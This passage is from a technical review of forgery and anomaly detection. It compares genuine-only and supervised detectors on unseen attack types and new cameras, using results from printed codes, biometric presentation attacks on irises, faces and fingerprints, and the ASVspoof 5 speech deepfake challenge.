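The narrowband labels let Deep SAD catch a similar attack that Deep SVDD had almost entirely missed, but they also made it miss half or more of the wideband attacks, nearly all of which Deep SVDD had caught. The other three detectors trained with labels had similar drops in detection, so the cause isn't specific to one loss function. Wideband labels did no harm, but they hardly helped with narrowband attacks.

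Deep SAD's inverse-distance penalty may explain why close anomalies have such a large effect. Its slope is 10,000 times as steep at a squared distance of 0.1 as at 10. Anomalies that start out near the normal samples therefore change the network far more than distant ones, which barely affect it.

The same happened with small pictures of clothes. With tops as the normal class and shirts as the labelled anomaly, Deep SAD caught 90% of pullovers, compared with 13% for Deep SVDD. But Deep SAD caught only 29% of boots, compared with 92% for Deep SVDD, and 12% of sneakers, compared with 55%. The autoencoder-based detectors still caught 90% of boots, perhaps because they are also trained to reconstruct normal images.

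An average would have hidden these losses, because mean detection over the eight unlabelled kinds of clothing was 38% without the shirts and 40% with them. *Deep Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* reports AUC averaged over many combinations of classes, and concludes that builders with any labelled samples should always prefer a method that uses them. That may be good advice for someone who faces a random mixture of anomalies, but a forger who can choose the type will look for one that the labelled samples made harder to detect, as the shirts did with the boots.

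Labelled anomalies very unlike the normal class sometimes improved detection of other types. When Ye and colleagues labelled sneakers instead of shirts, detection of sandals rose from 30% to 99%, and detection of no type fell by more than a percentage point. In satellite images with very damp grey soil as the normal class, labelling red soil raised Deep SAD's detection of every other soil.

Mixing close and distant labelled anomalies removed most of the harm, but not all. With equal numbers of shirts and sneakers in training, Deep SAD caught 95% of boots and 92% of sandals, but detection of trousers fell from 32% to 5%. Ye and colleagues point out that trousers are relatively unlike both labelled classes. By their distance measure, though, trousers are slightly closer to shirts than boots are to either class, so distance from the nearest known anomaly can't fully explain the drop.

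### How many outliers, and of what kind

Liznerski and colleagues got a much more encouraging result by training with photographs from an outside collection. In their ImageNet test, 30 kinds of object take turns as the normal class, and the other 29 are the anomalies. An ordinary classifier needed only about 256 random outside photographs of other things to beat the best specialised method, which had an AUC of 0.916. With the whole outside collection, the classifier reached 0.977. The hypersphere classifier did better than the ordinary one only with fewer than about 32 outside photographs, or fewer than 8 on CIFAR-10.

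They then tested how well the classifiers could do with a single training outlier. On ten of the ImageNet classes, the hypersphere classifier reached a mean AUC of 0.793 with the best outlier for each class, about the same as with 32 random ones. An evolutionary search chose these outliers by their AUC on the test set, so someone building a detector without test anomalies couldn't have picked them. The ordinary classifier had an AUC of 0.755 with its best outlier. With its worst, the AUC fell to 0.263, meaning that it usually ranked anomalies as more normal than the normal images.

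Outliers with colours like those of the normal images were often among the worst to use alone. Earlier work had found such close outliers useful, but Liznerski and colleagues suggest that this may not hold when there are only a few. *RODEO* (2025), which trains detectors to withstand deliberate tampering, proposes that outliers should be close to the normal data but clearly distinguishable from it, and also diverse, which a single outlier cannot be.

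Training on even one category of outlier can be enough to detect new categories when the anomalies are whole objects. A classifier trained to tell cars from beavers did well at separating cars from other things in a test that contained no beavers. A network can learn to tell cars from beavers by learning what cars look like, which also helps it tell cars from horses.

Most forgeries are subtler than that, and Liznerski and colleagues found that adding more random photographs made little difference for subtle manufacturing defects. Real defects are more informative but harder to get. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of factory machines, which are easy to record while they run properly but seldom break down. *Mixture Prototype Flow Matching for Open-Set Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2026) trains on ten real anomalies and reports mean scores of 0.966 for carpets and 0.983 for metal nuts. Those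 scores aren't directly comparable with the results for random photographs, because the test sets differ.

Training on borrowed outliers can also make a network too likely to treat familiar things as outliers when conditions change. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that such training improved detection of most new kinds of object, though not of handwritten digits. It also lowered an image classifier's accuracy by more than 10% when familiar objects appeared in altered conditions. An authenticator trained this way might similarly reject more genuine samples from a new camera.

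The narrowband attacks are therefore a better guide than the ImageNet photographs for someone building an authenticator. The forgeries most worth collecting are the ones that a detector trained only on genuine samples misses because they lie close to those samples. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that training on such forgeries brings both the largest gains and the largest losses.

### Newer tests

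*Rethinking Weak Supervision in Anomaly Detection* (Yao, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a much larger benchmark of 36 methods on 61 datasets, partly confirms this. One set of experiments, on tables of numbers, varied how far the known and unknown anomalies lay from normal samples, and gradually replaced known types with unknown ones in the test. When the known anomalies were far from normal samples and the unknown ones were close, specialised methods such as DevNet, which learns an anomaly score from a few labels, led at first, but their performance fell sharply as unknown types replaced known ones. On images of metal nuts, DevNet gave high scores to known kinds of defect and scores near zero to unknown ones.

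This result need not contradict Ye and colleagues' finding that distant labels were nearly harmless, because the two experiments use different baselines. Yao and colleagues measure how a method's performance changes as the share of unknown anomalies in the test set grows. In their experiment, the unknown anomalies are also harder to detect because they lie closer to normal samples. Ye and colleagues compare detectors trained with and without labels on the same anomalies. A method can do worse on unknown types than on known ones and still do better than it would have without labels.

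The ranking of methods does change in the newer benchmark. As the share of unknown types grew, performance fell less for ordinary boosted decision trees and tabular foundation models (networks pretrained on many tables, which classify a new table from a few examples) than for the specialised methods. Two methods that mainly model normal data hardly changed, except that the average precision of one of them, GANomaly, rose when the unknown types were far from normal. The scores of these two methods were usually no better than those of detectors trained without labels. Using known anomalies therefore seems worthwhile on this kind of data, but a loss function designed for anomaly detection doesn't guarantee better results on new types.

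A detector trained with a few labelled anomalies can do worse than detectors trained without labels, even when no new types appear. With 1% of the anomalies in the training data labelled, Deep SAD's average precision on image data was 0.268, below the median of 0.360 for detectors without labels. With all of them labelled, it reached 0.826. Unlabelled anomalies in the training data can also harm detection. To find them, *IMPACT* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates how discarding each supposedly normal sample would change the error on a validation set. It relabels a sample as an anomaly if discarding it would reduce that error.

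Many deployed detectors get their labels from the cases they flag, which adds a further bias toward the types they already catch. Gronewald, Scherer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Machine learning for journal entry testing*, simulated an auditor who checks the most suspicious entries in a company's accounts and feeds the answers back to Deep SAD. Feedback raised the number of anomalies found per 100 reviews from 40.0 to 68.3, but the number of anomaly types found, out of eight, rose only from 2.7 to 3.0. Retraining without the auditor's answers found just as many types. An authenticator that learns from the forgeries it catches could likewise catch more of them every month without ever finding a type it has been missing.

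### The direction of departure

The results for printed codes and radio recordings seem to conflict. Training on close forgeries helped against every other photocopy, but training on close attacks harmed detection of wideband ones. A plausible explanation, though only an inference, is that all the photocopies differed from the originals in the same way. Copying degraded the dots, and the cruder machine degraded them more, so a network that can detect slight degradation can also detect severe degradation. A wideband attack is not a stronger version of a narrowband one, so a network that learns mainly what makes narrowband attacks unusual may miss it.

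In an invented example, genuine samples have independent measurements, each with a standard deviation of 1. A detector trained on a known forgery measures samples only along the direction in which that forgery differs from the genuine average, and rejects any sample more than 1.96 from the average along that direction. A new type of forgery differs from the genuine average by 4, in a direction at some angle to the known forgery's.

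| Angle between the known and new departures | 0° | 30° | 60° | 75° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New forgeries caught | 98% | 93% | 52% | 18% | 5% |

A genuine-only detector that adds up the squared measurements does equally well whatever the angle between the known and new forgeries. With two measurements it catches 96% of the new forgeries, so training on the known forgery helps only if the angle is below about 23°. With 100 measurements it catches only 29%, because noise in the other measurements hides the difference, and training on the known forgery helps up to about 70°. So a known forgery that differs somewhat from the new one helps more when genuine samples are harder to model.

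Ye and colleagues' data allow a rough check. They list how far apart their classes lie, and the numbers behave like squared distances between class averages. (They can't be ordinary distances, because red soil is 8.48 from the normal soil, while damp grey soil is 3.63 from the normal soil and 4.39 from red soil. The detour would be shorter than the straight line.) If $d_K$ and $d_N$ are the squared distances of the known and new anomalies from the normal class, and $d_{KN}$ is the squared distance between them, then the angle $\theta$ between their departures satisfies

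$$\cos\theta=\frac{d_K+d_N-d_{KN}}{2\sqrt{d_K\,d_N}}$$

| Labelled anomaly | New anomaly | Angle | Detected without labels | Detected with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damp grey soil | Red soil | 46° | 67% | 92% |
| Shirts | Sneakers | about 61° | 55% | 12% |
| Narrowband attack | Wideband attack | 78° | 99% | 50% |

*Detection rates for Deep SVDD and Deep SAD from Ye and colleagues; angles calculated from their distances.*

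The labels helped at the smallest angle and hurt at the two larger ones. Three pairs are very little evidence, and the angles are between raw measurements, which a network may stretch or shrink before it classifies a sample. Still, the results could easily have shown the opposite pattern.

The direction in which forgeries differ from originals doesn't explain every result on the printed codes. A network trained as an ordinary classifier on only the cruder photocopies accepted almost all the closer ones, although both kinds presumably differed in the same direction. Its training didn't require a boundary close to the originals. The detectors that Ye and colleagues tested with labels all kept a model of normal data, which may be why distant labeled anomalies harmed them so little. Someone building a detector with only crude forgeries therefore has good reason to avoid an ordinary classifier.

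### A rule for using known forgeries

A cautious builder can train one detector on close known forgeries and another on genuine samples only, then reject any input that fails either. The two detectors have to split the permitted false rejections. In the example with two measurements, if each detector may falsely reject 2.5% of genuine samples, the pair still catches at least 96% of new forgeries in the known direction and 92% of those at right angles to it. With 100 measurements, the pair catches only about 20% of forgeries at right angles, but the detector trained on the known forgery would catch just 5% by itself.

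The second detector is worth the false rejections it causes unless there is a physical reason for new forgeries to differ from genuine samples in a known way. Such a reason exists for printed codes as long as every copy loses detail, but not for face authentication, where the forgery may be a flat photograph or a silicone mask.

Another option is to add artificial anomalies to the training set alongside the known ones. *Bridging Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Anomaly Detection* (2025) does this and proves that neural network classifiers trained this way converge at the best possible rate. The classifier learns to reject samples in regions where the training set has neither genuine samples nor known forgeries. In the earlier example, tablets measure about 0 when genuine and about 4 when counterfeit. If artificial forgeries spread evenly between −10 and 10 replace half of the training forgeries,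 the odds that a tablet measuring −6 is counterfeit are about 4 million to 1. The ordinary two-class rule classified the same tablet as almost certainly genuine. In many dimensions, though, evenly spread points are too sparse to surround the genuine class.

A leave-one-attack-out test is the check for whichever method a builder chooses. The builder sets the new detector and a genuine-only detector to the same false rejection rate, then records the relative scoring bias for each held-back forgery type. The lowest value matters more than the average if forgers can choose which type to use.

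Printed codes would also be good for testing the explanation by direction. A researcher could make one set of copies with the right dots but too much ink spread, and another with realistic ink but some wrong dots. Before training on any copies, the researcher would measure the angle between the two sets' departures from genuine codes in the embedding of a network trained only on genuine codes. If the explanation is right, training on either set should worsen detection of the other when the angle is large and improve it when the angle is small. Repeating this with mixtures of the two faults would give a range of angles. If the losses were unrelated to the angle, the explanation would be wrong, and a builder would have to rely on the held-back types alone.

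## Tests on left-out attack types and new cameras in biometrics

Researchers have compared genuine-only and supervised detectors on unseen biometric forgeries for about ten years. In the first comparisons on faces, genuine-only training did as well as supervised training or better. Later tests showed that supervised detectors often miss a new attack type, genuine-only detectors often mistake genuine samples from a new camera for attacks, and some attacks get past both.

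### Early comparisons on faces and fingerprints

In 2017, Arashloo, Kittler and Christmas tested 20 one-class and two-class face systems on attack types that were missing from the training data. Arashloo and Kittler later wrote that the one-class systems could do as well as the two-class ones. Equal performance favours the one-class approach because it doesn't require collecting any attacks.

In *On Effectiveness of Anomaly Detection Approaches against Unseen Presentation Attacks*, Nikisins, Mohammadi and colleagues (2018) merged three public face collections, kept the test attack types out of training, and modelled only the genuine pictures. They reported that their systems handled unseen attacks better than two-class systems did, with less training data. But two of the three collections, Replay-Attack and MSU MFSD, mainly contain printed photographs and screen replays, so an "unseen" attack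 there was usually another flat picture of a face.

Arashloo and Kittler then narrowed the genuine class from faces in general to one customer's face, training a separate one-class model on each person's enrolment pictures and setting a separate threshold for each person. The features that a detector uses vary with the person as well as with the attack, so a single model of all genuine faces has to accept a wide range of features. A face-recognition system already has the customer's claimed identity, so it can pick the right model. The separate models and the separate thresholds each improved detection by a large margin. The models also worked well on embeddings from a network trained to recognise faces, so a phone could use one embedding for both recognition and attack detection.

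Fingerprint results were less encouraging. Ding and Ross built an ensemble of one-class support vector machines, trained only on genuine prints, in 2016. *Fingerprint Spoof Generalization* (2019) lists its equal error rate on a 2011 competition dataset as 17.6%, which means rejecting more than one genuine finger in six. Engelsma and Jain still argued for one-class training in *Generalizing Fingerprint Spoof Detector* (2019), because a two-class detector tends to overfit to the fake materials in its training set. They also warned that a good one-class model needs a large and diverse collection of live prints.

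In an early iris study from 2016, Sequeira and colleagues found that a one-class approach made more errors than a conventional one, according to *State Of The Art In Open-Set Iris Presentation Attack Detection*. The results varied by attack type and choice of features. The researchers still considered the one-class approach more realistic because it assumes less about the attacks.

### Irises with one attack type left out

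In a much larger test from the same paper, researchers at the University of Notre Dame merged 26 public collections with their own new images, for a total of 458,790 images of live irises and seven attack types. When the training data included every type, a supervised network called D-NetPAD accepted 0.18% of attacks and rejected 0.06% of genuine irises. The researchers call this version of the problem solved.

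The same methods failed when one attack type was left out of training. Textured contact lenses, which cover much of the iris with an artificial pattern, were among the hardest to detect. Without them in the training data, no method classified more than 28% of the test images correctly, and most scored about 16%. A detector that accepted every image would also have scored about 16%, because that was the share of genuine images in the test. A hybrid method, which trained a network to reconstruct only live irises and then trained a small classifier on both classes, reached 19%.

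Textured lenses mainly hide the wearer's own identity. So failing to detect them matters more at a border, where a traveller may want to avoid recognition, than on a phone, where the attacker has to match somebody else's iris.

Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Failure Analysis of Vision Foundation Models*, repeated the exercise with five networks pretrained on very large image collections, including CLIP and DINOv3. With contact lenses left out, equal error rates were typically close to 50%, which is chance. Anand and colleagues first froze each network and trained a small classifier on its embeddings. They then tried low-rank adaptation, which adds a few trainable weights inside the frozen network. Adaptation often made new attack types harder to detect. With generated irises left out, for example, it raised DINOv3's equal error rate from 34.8% to 49.7%. Ojha and colleagues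 had similarly found that letting training alter CLIP's weights hurt detection of AI-generated images from new generators.

Both iris studies count diseased eyes as an attack type because such eyes look abnormal and can cause recognition to fail. But a patient with a cataract is a genuine user, so accepting diseased eyes may be correct for an authenticator. A detector's average over all the left-out types can therefore make it look worse than it is.

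### A genuine-only iris model beside supervised networks

Sharma, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Diff-IrisPAD*, give results for a genuine-only model and five supervised networks on the same eight attack types. Their model learns to repair damaged pictures of genuine irises. During training, it works with images that lie between a damaged picture and the clean one:

$$x_t=(1-m_t)\,x_{\text{damaged}}+m_t\,x_{\text{clean}}+\sqrt{\delta_t}\,\varepsilon$$

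Here $m_t$ sets the mixture, $\varepsilon$ is random noise and $\delta_t$ controls its strength. An ordinary diffusion model starts from pure noise, whereas this one starts from the damaged picture and so keeps more of the original. To check an iris, the system takes these steps:

1. Crop the picture to the iris, then damage it with noise, blur and a loss of resolution.
2. Restore it with the diffusion model.
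3. Compare the restored picture with the original, using the features of a pretrained network, and reject the iris if the difference is above the threshold.

Sharma and colleagues trained the model on 28,056 genuine images. They set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the scores of another 5,276 genuine images, without using any attacks. They tested on 12,926 genuine images and 50,612 attacks. For the supervised networks, they removed one attack type at a time from the training data.

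| Attack type under test | Genuine-only model | Five supervised networks, type left out |
|---|---|---|
| Artefacts | 1 | 72–87 |
| Post-mortem eyes | 4 | 35–62 |
| Fakes with add-ons | 3 | 0–13 |
| Textured contact lenses | 82 | 96–99 |
| Generated irises | 83 | 46–60 |
| Prints | 47 | 15–44 |
| Electronic displays | 39 | 10–41 |
| Print and display combined | 40 | 0–7 |
| *Genuine irises rejected* | *11* | *0.5–5* |

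*Share of each attack type accepted, in percent, with the share of genuine irises rejected in the last row. From Sharma and colleagues.*

The first two rows are the best evidence for one-class training in this comparison. The networks had been trained on seven other kinds of attack and still accepted most artefacts, while the genuine-only model rejected nearly all of them. It also detected about 96% of post-mortem eyes. Those images came from an IriShield scanner and an Olympus camera, and Sharma and colleagues don't name either device for any other collection. If the genuine training images came from other devices, the model may have been responding partly to the difference in camera.

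Neither approach can detect contact lenses reliably. A lens sits on a live eye and its pattern imitates iris texture, so a model of genuine irises may not flag it. The genuine-only model also accepted 83% of generated irises, considerably more than any of the networks. A generator trained to imitate genuine irises should produce images that such a model can restore well.

When each of the eight attack types counts equally, the mean of the two error rates is 24.3% for Sharma and colleagues' genuine-only model, 20.8% for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, and 19.9% for DINOv2, a network pretrained without labels. The other three networks fall between 21% and 23%. These averages don't support Sharma and colleagues' claim that their model is the more robust approach to unseen attacks.

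The comparison is harder to interpret because the models' thresholds are not equally strict. The genuine-only model accepts about as many attacks as the networks, on average 37% compared with 38% to 44%. But it rejects 11% of genuine irises, at least three times the networks' averages of 1.5% to 3.2%. The networks would probably catch more attacks if their thresholds were set to reject the same share of genuine irises.

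In the Notre Dame study, changing D-NetPAD's threshold reduced the share of attacks it accepted from 57% to 12% on images from a 2020 competition, while the false rejection rate rose only from 0.02% to 0.9%. The test included attack types from the training data, so the same change might help less against new ones.

The networks' advantage over the genuine-only model depends largely on the "print and display" row. When Sharma and colleagues left this attack type out, prints and displays both stayed in training, so the networks had already learned from both components. Without that row, the genuine-only model's mean error is 24.1%, and the five networks' mean errors range from 22.6% to 25.9%.

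The Notre Dame researchers treated a similar case more strictly. One of their attack types was a printed picture of an eye wearing a textured lens, and when they left it out of training, they also left out ordinary prints and ordinary lenses. Five of the six individual methods then accepted at least 95% of these attacks. The sixth accepted almost none, but it also rejected nearly every genuine iris.

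Other genuine-only models did far worse than the new one. Sharma and colleagues also tested f-AnoGAN, an older method that reconstructs images with a generator. It rejected 9.6% of genuine irises. Rejecting images at random at that rate would accept 90.4% of attacks, and f-AnoGAN accepted more than that for six of the eight attack types. A second method, AnoDDPM, had an equal error rate of 75% on electronic displays because it tended to rate attacks as more normal than genuine irises.

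### What 10% false rejection costs when attacks are rare

An 11% false rejection rate may look acceptable in a laboratory where attacks outnumber genuine samples. In ordinary use, nearly everyone is honest. If $\pi$ is the share of attempts that are attacks, $d$ the share of attacks caught and $r$ the false rejection rate, then the share of rejections that are attacks is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d+(1-\pi)r}$$

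Suppose a bank runs 100,000 biometric checks a day and one in 1,000 is an attack. At a false rejection rate of 10%, the detector turns away 9,990 of the 99,900 honest customers. Even if it catches all 100 attacks, 99% of the people it rejects are honest.

A detector with a false rejection rate of 1% would turn away only 999 customers. If the stricter detector catches 50 more attacks, the bank turns away about 180 extra customers for each of them. The stricter detector is worth using only if accepting an attack costs the bank more than 180 times as much as turning away a customer. If one check in ten were an attack, and half of all attacks still got past the other detector but not the stricter one, the ratio would fall to fewer than two customers per attack.

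The bank could let people try again. If attempts were independent, a 10% rejection rate would mean that only 1% of honest customers failed twice. But many causes of rejection, such as an eye condition or an unusual phone camera, persist from one attempt to the next, so the customers affected might fail every time.

### When a new camera looks like an attack

A new camera can push many genuine samples past the threshold at once, as a change of printer did with one-class models of printed codes.

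Long, Zhang and Shan (2024), in *Confidence Aware Learning for Reliable Face Anti-spoofing*, trained detectors on four public face datasets and tested them on four others with different cameras, lighting and backgrounds. The training attacks were prints and video replays. One test dataset, SiW, contains the same two kinds of attack under new conditions, and another, HKBU-MARs, contains only three-dimensional masks.

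| Detector | SiW: familiar attacks | HKBU-MARs: masks | Mean of four collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain supervised network | 0.976 | 0.853 | 0.905 |
| SA-FAS, supervised, aligns the training collections | 0.983 | 0.757 | 0.875 |
| OC-SCM, genuine faces only | 0.461 | 0.447 | 0.534 |

*AUC under new conditions, from Long and colleagues.*

The genuine-only detector was no better than chance, even on ordinary prints and replays. New attack types can't explain the gap on SiW, because the supervised networks had trained on both prints and replays. In another experiment, Long and colleagues changed only the conditions, not the attack types. The genuine-only detector's mean AUC was 0.745, while most of the supervised methods scored above 0.95. This is only one genuine-only method, and the one that repaired irises might do better. But George and Marcel's hybrid, which models the genuine class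 tightly, also performed poorly when they trained it on colour images from one database and tested it on another.

Supporters of one-class training often argue that genuine faces vary less than attacks do. But in WMCA, a collection filmed partly against a uniform green background, Long and colleagues found that live faces tended to lie further from the training data than attacks did. The assumption may hold for faces but fail for pictures of them, which also vary with the room and the camera.

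SA-FAS, a supervised method, is trained to make features similar across the training collections so that the detector ignores differences between cameras. It did slightly better than the plain network on SiW but much worse on masks, possibly because training suppressed every difference that didn't help detect prints and replays, including some that would have revealed a mask.

Long and colleagues' own method sends unfamiliar pictures to a human reviewer instead of classifying them. It fits one bell-shaped cluster to the embeddings of live faces, one to prints and one to replays, and treats a picture as unfamiliar if it is far from all three. Setting aside the least familiar half of the pictures raised the mean AUC from 0.908 to 0.958. When they fitted a single cluster to all the training data instead, setting aside half lowered the mean from 0.907 to 0.839. Known attacks were therefore useful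 even for recognising unfamiliar pictures. The method is expensive, however, if people have to review half of all attempts.

### Adding more varied genuine samples

Someone building a one-class detector can argue that the training pictures were not varied enough, and that pictures of real faces are easy to find. Abduh and Ivrissimtzis (2020) tested this idea with an autoencoder in *Use of in-the-wild images for anomaly detection in face anti-spoofing*. They first trained it on 1,027 genuine pictures from Replay-Attack, then added 163 faces from the internet, and finally 269 from two general face databases. The unseen test database, NUAA, consists of webcam pictures and printed photographs.

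| Genuine training images | AUC on Replay-Attack | AUC on NUAA | Average error on NUAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay-Attack only | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.50 |
| With internet faces | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| With internet faces and two more databases | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

*From Abduh and Ivrissimtzis. The average error is the mean of the false acceptance and false rejection rates.*

At first, the autoencoder reconstructed NUAA's printed photographs more accurately than its live faces, which is why the AUC was so far below 0.5. The extra faces corrected most of this but made the detector worse on the original database. The average error stayed at 0.50 throughout, the same as if the detector had accepted every image or rejected every image. Abduh and Ivrissimtzis had chosen the threshold on a validation set with no NUAA images, and it didn't work on NUAA.

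A developer could reset the threshold using genuine pictures from the new camera. This would bring the false rejection rate to the chosen level, but an AUC of 0.61 means the scores separate attacks from genuine faces poorly. If genuine and attack scores followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejected 10% of genuine faces would catch only about 19% of attacks.

In *Unsupervised Fingerphoto Presentation Attack Detection With Diffusion Models*, Li, Ramachandra and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on fingerphotos, which are phone pictures of a fingertip. They trained a diffusion model on genuine images from one or both of two collections, named after Clarkson University and the Norwegian university NTNU.

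| Genuine training images | Tested on Clarkson | Tested on NTNU |
|---|---|---|
| Clarkson | 4–13 | 83–96 |
| NTNU | 12–46 | 34–40 |
| Both | 12–40 | 25–31 |

*Genuine fingers rejected, in percent, when the detector accepts 10% of attacks. Each range covers the attack types in that collection. From Li and colleagues.*

The model trained on Clarkson images was nearly useless on NTNU images. The new conditions explain only part of this, because the NTNU attacks (prints and screens) were also hard for the model trained on NTNU's own genuine images. Adding NTNU images to the training set helped on NTNU but raised the errors on Clarkson. On Clarkson's photo-paper attack, for example, false rejections rose from 13% to 40%. A model that accepts genuine samples from two set-ups has a wider boundary, and some attacks fall inside it.

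A third collection, HDA, shows how a new camera can also make a genuine-only detector look better than it is. HDA contains only attacks, so Li and colleagues paired them with genuine images from the training collection. With the Clarkson model, stopping 90% of HDA's paper prints required no false rejections, while stopping 90% of NTNU's paper prints required rejecting 88% of genuine NTNU fingers. Li and colleagues suggest that HDA and Clarkson may have had similar capture settings. The model may instead have rejected HDA pictures for looking unfamiliar, which was always correct because every one was an attack. The effect isn't uniform, since the NTNU model had trouble with several of HDA's other materials. To avoid this problem, a tester needs genuine and forged samples from the same camera.

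### New cameras for supervised detectors

*Fingerprint Spoof Generalization* notes that supervised fingerprint networks also generalise poorly from one sensor to another. A new sensor changes the images of both genuine prints and fakes, so the features that separated them in training may no longer do so.

Anand and colleagues got better results on irises when they left out a collection instead of an attack type. DINOv2's equal error rate on the Warsaw images from a 2017 competition was 7.3% with the network frozen and 1.8% after adaptation. Adaptation often helped on left-out collections but often hurt on left-out attack types. A developer who tested the detector only on new collections could therefore choose the version that was weaker against new attacks.

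The Warsaw result is a weaker test of new cameras than it seems, because some training images from other collections were taken with the same model of scanner. The networks did much worse when the images changed from near-infrared, which iris scanners normally use, to visible light. The best of them, OpenVision, had an equal error rate of 18.1% when frozen and 47.7% after adaptation.

An attack can also be new to a detector when the training data includes other attacks of the same type. One left-out collection contained synthetic irises, and the training data still included 10,000 synthetic irises from another source. Equal error rates were typically above 47%, so learning to detect one generator's irises didn't help with the other's.

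### Comparing people with their own records

Client-specific models avoid some of these problems because they compare new pictures of a person with that person's enrolment pictures. On a phone, the same camera often takes both, so the conditions change less. The manufacturer of a printed code gets a similar benefit from photographing each label at the factory.

*Improving fingerprint presentation attack detection* (Micheletto, Orrù and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to fingerprints. Earlier work found that genuine prints from one person lie close together in a detector's embedding, while genuine prints from other people partly overlap with the fakes. A boundary around everyone's genuine prints would therefore admit some fakes that a boundary around one person's would exclude.

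Their method adds a second check to an existing detector, using the person's enrolled prints together with a stored set of genuine and fake prints from other people. It asks three questions about the new print:

1. Is its nearest neighbour a genuine print of the same finger?
2. With that finger's prints removed, is its nearest neighbour a genuine print of another finger of the same person?
3. With all of that person's prints removed, is its nearest neighbour a genuine print?

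The system accepts the print if all three answers are yes and rejects it if all three are no. If the answers are mixed, it uses whichever decision worked best on the stored set, which may be the original detector's. Micheletto and colleagues report that the addition improves several existing detectors. The addition needs fakes, but not fakes of each user's own fingers, which would be impractical to make.

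The approach can't help when the system has no record of the person, as with a traveller who wears textured lenses to avoid being recognised. The camera problem may also return when a customer changes phones, unless the bank asks for new enrolment pictures. The bank would then need some other way to check that those pictures are genuine.

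## Tests on deepfakes made after training, and the case for rapid retraining

In a leave-one-attack-out test, the researchers who build the detector usually choose which forgeries to hold back. A harder test uses forgeries they did not choose, such as attacks that competition organisers keep secret, videos from generators newer than the detector, or deepfakes found on social media. Detectors that did well in the laboratory often do badly on these. Some researchers have concluded that they should put less effort into anticipating new forgeries and instead retrain as soon as one appears.

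### Secret attacks in a speech competition

The ASVspoof 5 training set contained 18,797 genuine recordings and 163,560 fakes from eight attack types. The development set contained eight other attack types, and the evaluation set contained sixteen more, with 542,086 fakes and 138,688 genuine recordings. No speaker appeared in more than one set. The volunteers who made the later fakes had tuned them against stand-in detectors, much like the forger in El-Yaniv and Nisenson's game. The organisers compressed many of the evaluation recordings, both genuine and fake, so errors can come from new attacks, domain shift or both.

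Competitors could use only the supplied data in the closed condition, but could add outside recordings and pretrained speech networks in the open condition. Wang and colleagues report equal error rates of 29.1% and 36.0% for two baseline detectors whose designs had worked well in earlier rounds. The best closed entry reached 8.6% and the best open entry 2.6%. Most of the leading open entries used networks such as wav2vec 2.0, which learn general features of speech from large unlabelled collections. The team that won the open condition had an error rate of 14.3% in the closed condition, which suggests how much outside material can help.

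Both winners ranked recordings well but would have passed practically every fake at the threshold the organisers fixed in advance. That threshold, about −0.64, assumed that scores were a kind of log-odds, but the winners had scaled theirs to between 0 and 1. The organisers had encouraged calibrated scores without requiring them. The third-placed closed entry shows that calibration was possible, since its detection cost at the fixed threshold was 0.298, almost exactly the lowest it could have achieved with any threshold.

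Two teams also published their results on the development attacks. In *BUT Systems and Analyses for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge*, Rohdin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used an ordinary image-style network in the closed condition and added pretrained speech networks in the open one. In *XMUspeech Systems for the ASVspoof 5 Challenge*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2025) combined several detectors in both conditions.

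| Entry | Condition | Development attacks | Evaluation attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline (AASIST) | closed | 15.2 | 29.1 |
| Rohdin and colleagues | closed | 12.2 | 23.3 |
| Li and colleagues | closed | 5.0 | 20.5 |
| Rohdin and colleagues | open | 3.0 | 9.3 |
| Li and colleagues | open | 3.9 | 9.4 |

*Equal error rates in percent, from the two teams' papers.*

The attacks in both the development and evaluation sets were absent from the training data, yet the error was roughly two to four times as high on the evaluation set. That set had compression and deliberately misleading fakes that the development set lacked. The development attacks were also no longer fully unseen, because the teams had used that set to choose their systems, and Li and colleagues had used it to decide how to combine their detectors.

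Rohdin and colleagues noticed that three of the new development attacks were easy to separate from genuine speech, probably because they shared components with attacks in the training set. Another attack, which joined short pieces of genuine recordings, was hard to separate.

### Learning from real speech first

Reality Defender, which sells deepfake detection, entered a system that is trained on real speech before any fakes. Zhu, Goel and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learn from Real* that the way people speak depends partly on what they are saying. Mood, for example, affects both tone and choice of words. A synthesiser might produce a convincing tone and convincing words that don't quite match.

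The first stage of training uses 6,000 genuine recordings. At each moment $t$, the system computes one embedding of the speaker's style, $S_t$, and one of the content, $L_t$. Training minimises

$$\frac1T\sum_t\lVert S_t-L_t\rVert^2+\lambda\left(\lVert\bar S\bar S^\top-I\rVert^2+\lVert\bar L\bar L^\top-I\rVert^2\right)$$

The first term makes the two embeddings agree on genuine speech. The second term penalises redundant features, which stops the networks from reaching perfect agreement by giving every recording the same embedding. In the second term, the bars mark averages over time and $I$ is the identity matrix.

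In the second stage, a classifier learns from the competition's labelled fakes, using these embeddings together with those of a frozen speech network. The training is therefore hybrid, despite the paper's title. The entry had an equal error rate of 5.6% and came ninth in the open condition, ahead of every other entry known to use a single detector. On a subset of the evaluation data, the first stage cut the error rate from 13.4% to 7.1%, and randomly distorting the training recordings in the second stage then cut it to 3.6%. This standard augmentation gave about the same proportional reduction as the first stage's training on real speech.

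One attack, which used a ready-made copy of the voice-cloning program YourTTS, was much harder for this system to detect than the other fifteen. Rohdin and colleagues had found a different copy of YourTTS easy to detect among the development attacks, which they attributed to its resemblance to a synthesiser in the training set. Evidently, a fake made with a familiar algorithm is not always easy to detect. When the organisers altered one synthesiser's output to mislead detectors, the system's detection cost on those fakes rose from 0.03 to 0.10.

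Li and colleagues tried one-class softmax, which pulls genuine speech towards a single direction, and got an equal error rate of 25.8% on the evaluation subset. A variant with a separate centre for each of the 400 training speakers lowered this to 18.1% with the same network, so a single tight cluster seems to have described so many voices poorly. The baseline with an ordinary loss scored 16.3%, but it used a different network. Giving that network ten seconds of audio instead of four lowered its error to 12.3%, so a routine setting such as input length can matter as much as the choice of loss.

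All the entries described here learned from labelled fakes, so their results can't settle whether genuine-only training would have done better.

### Deepfakes from social media and new video generators

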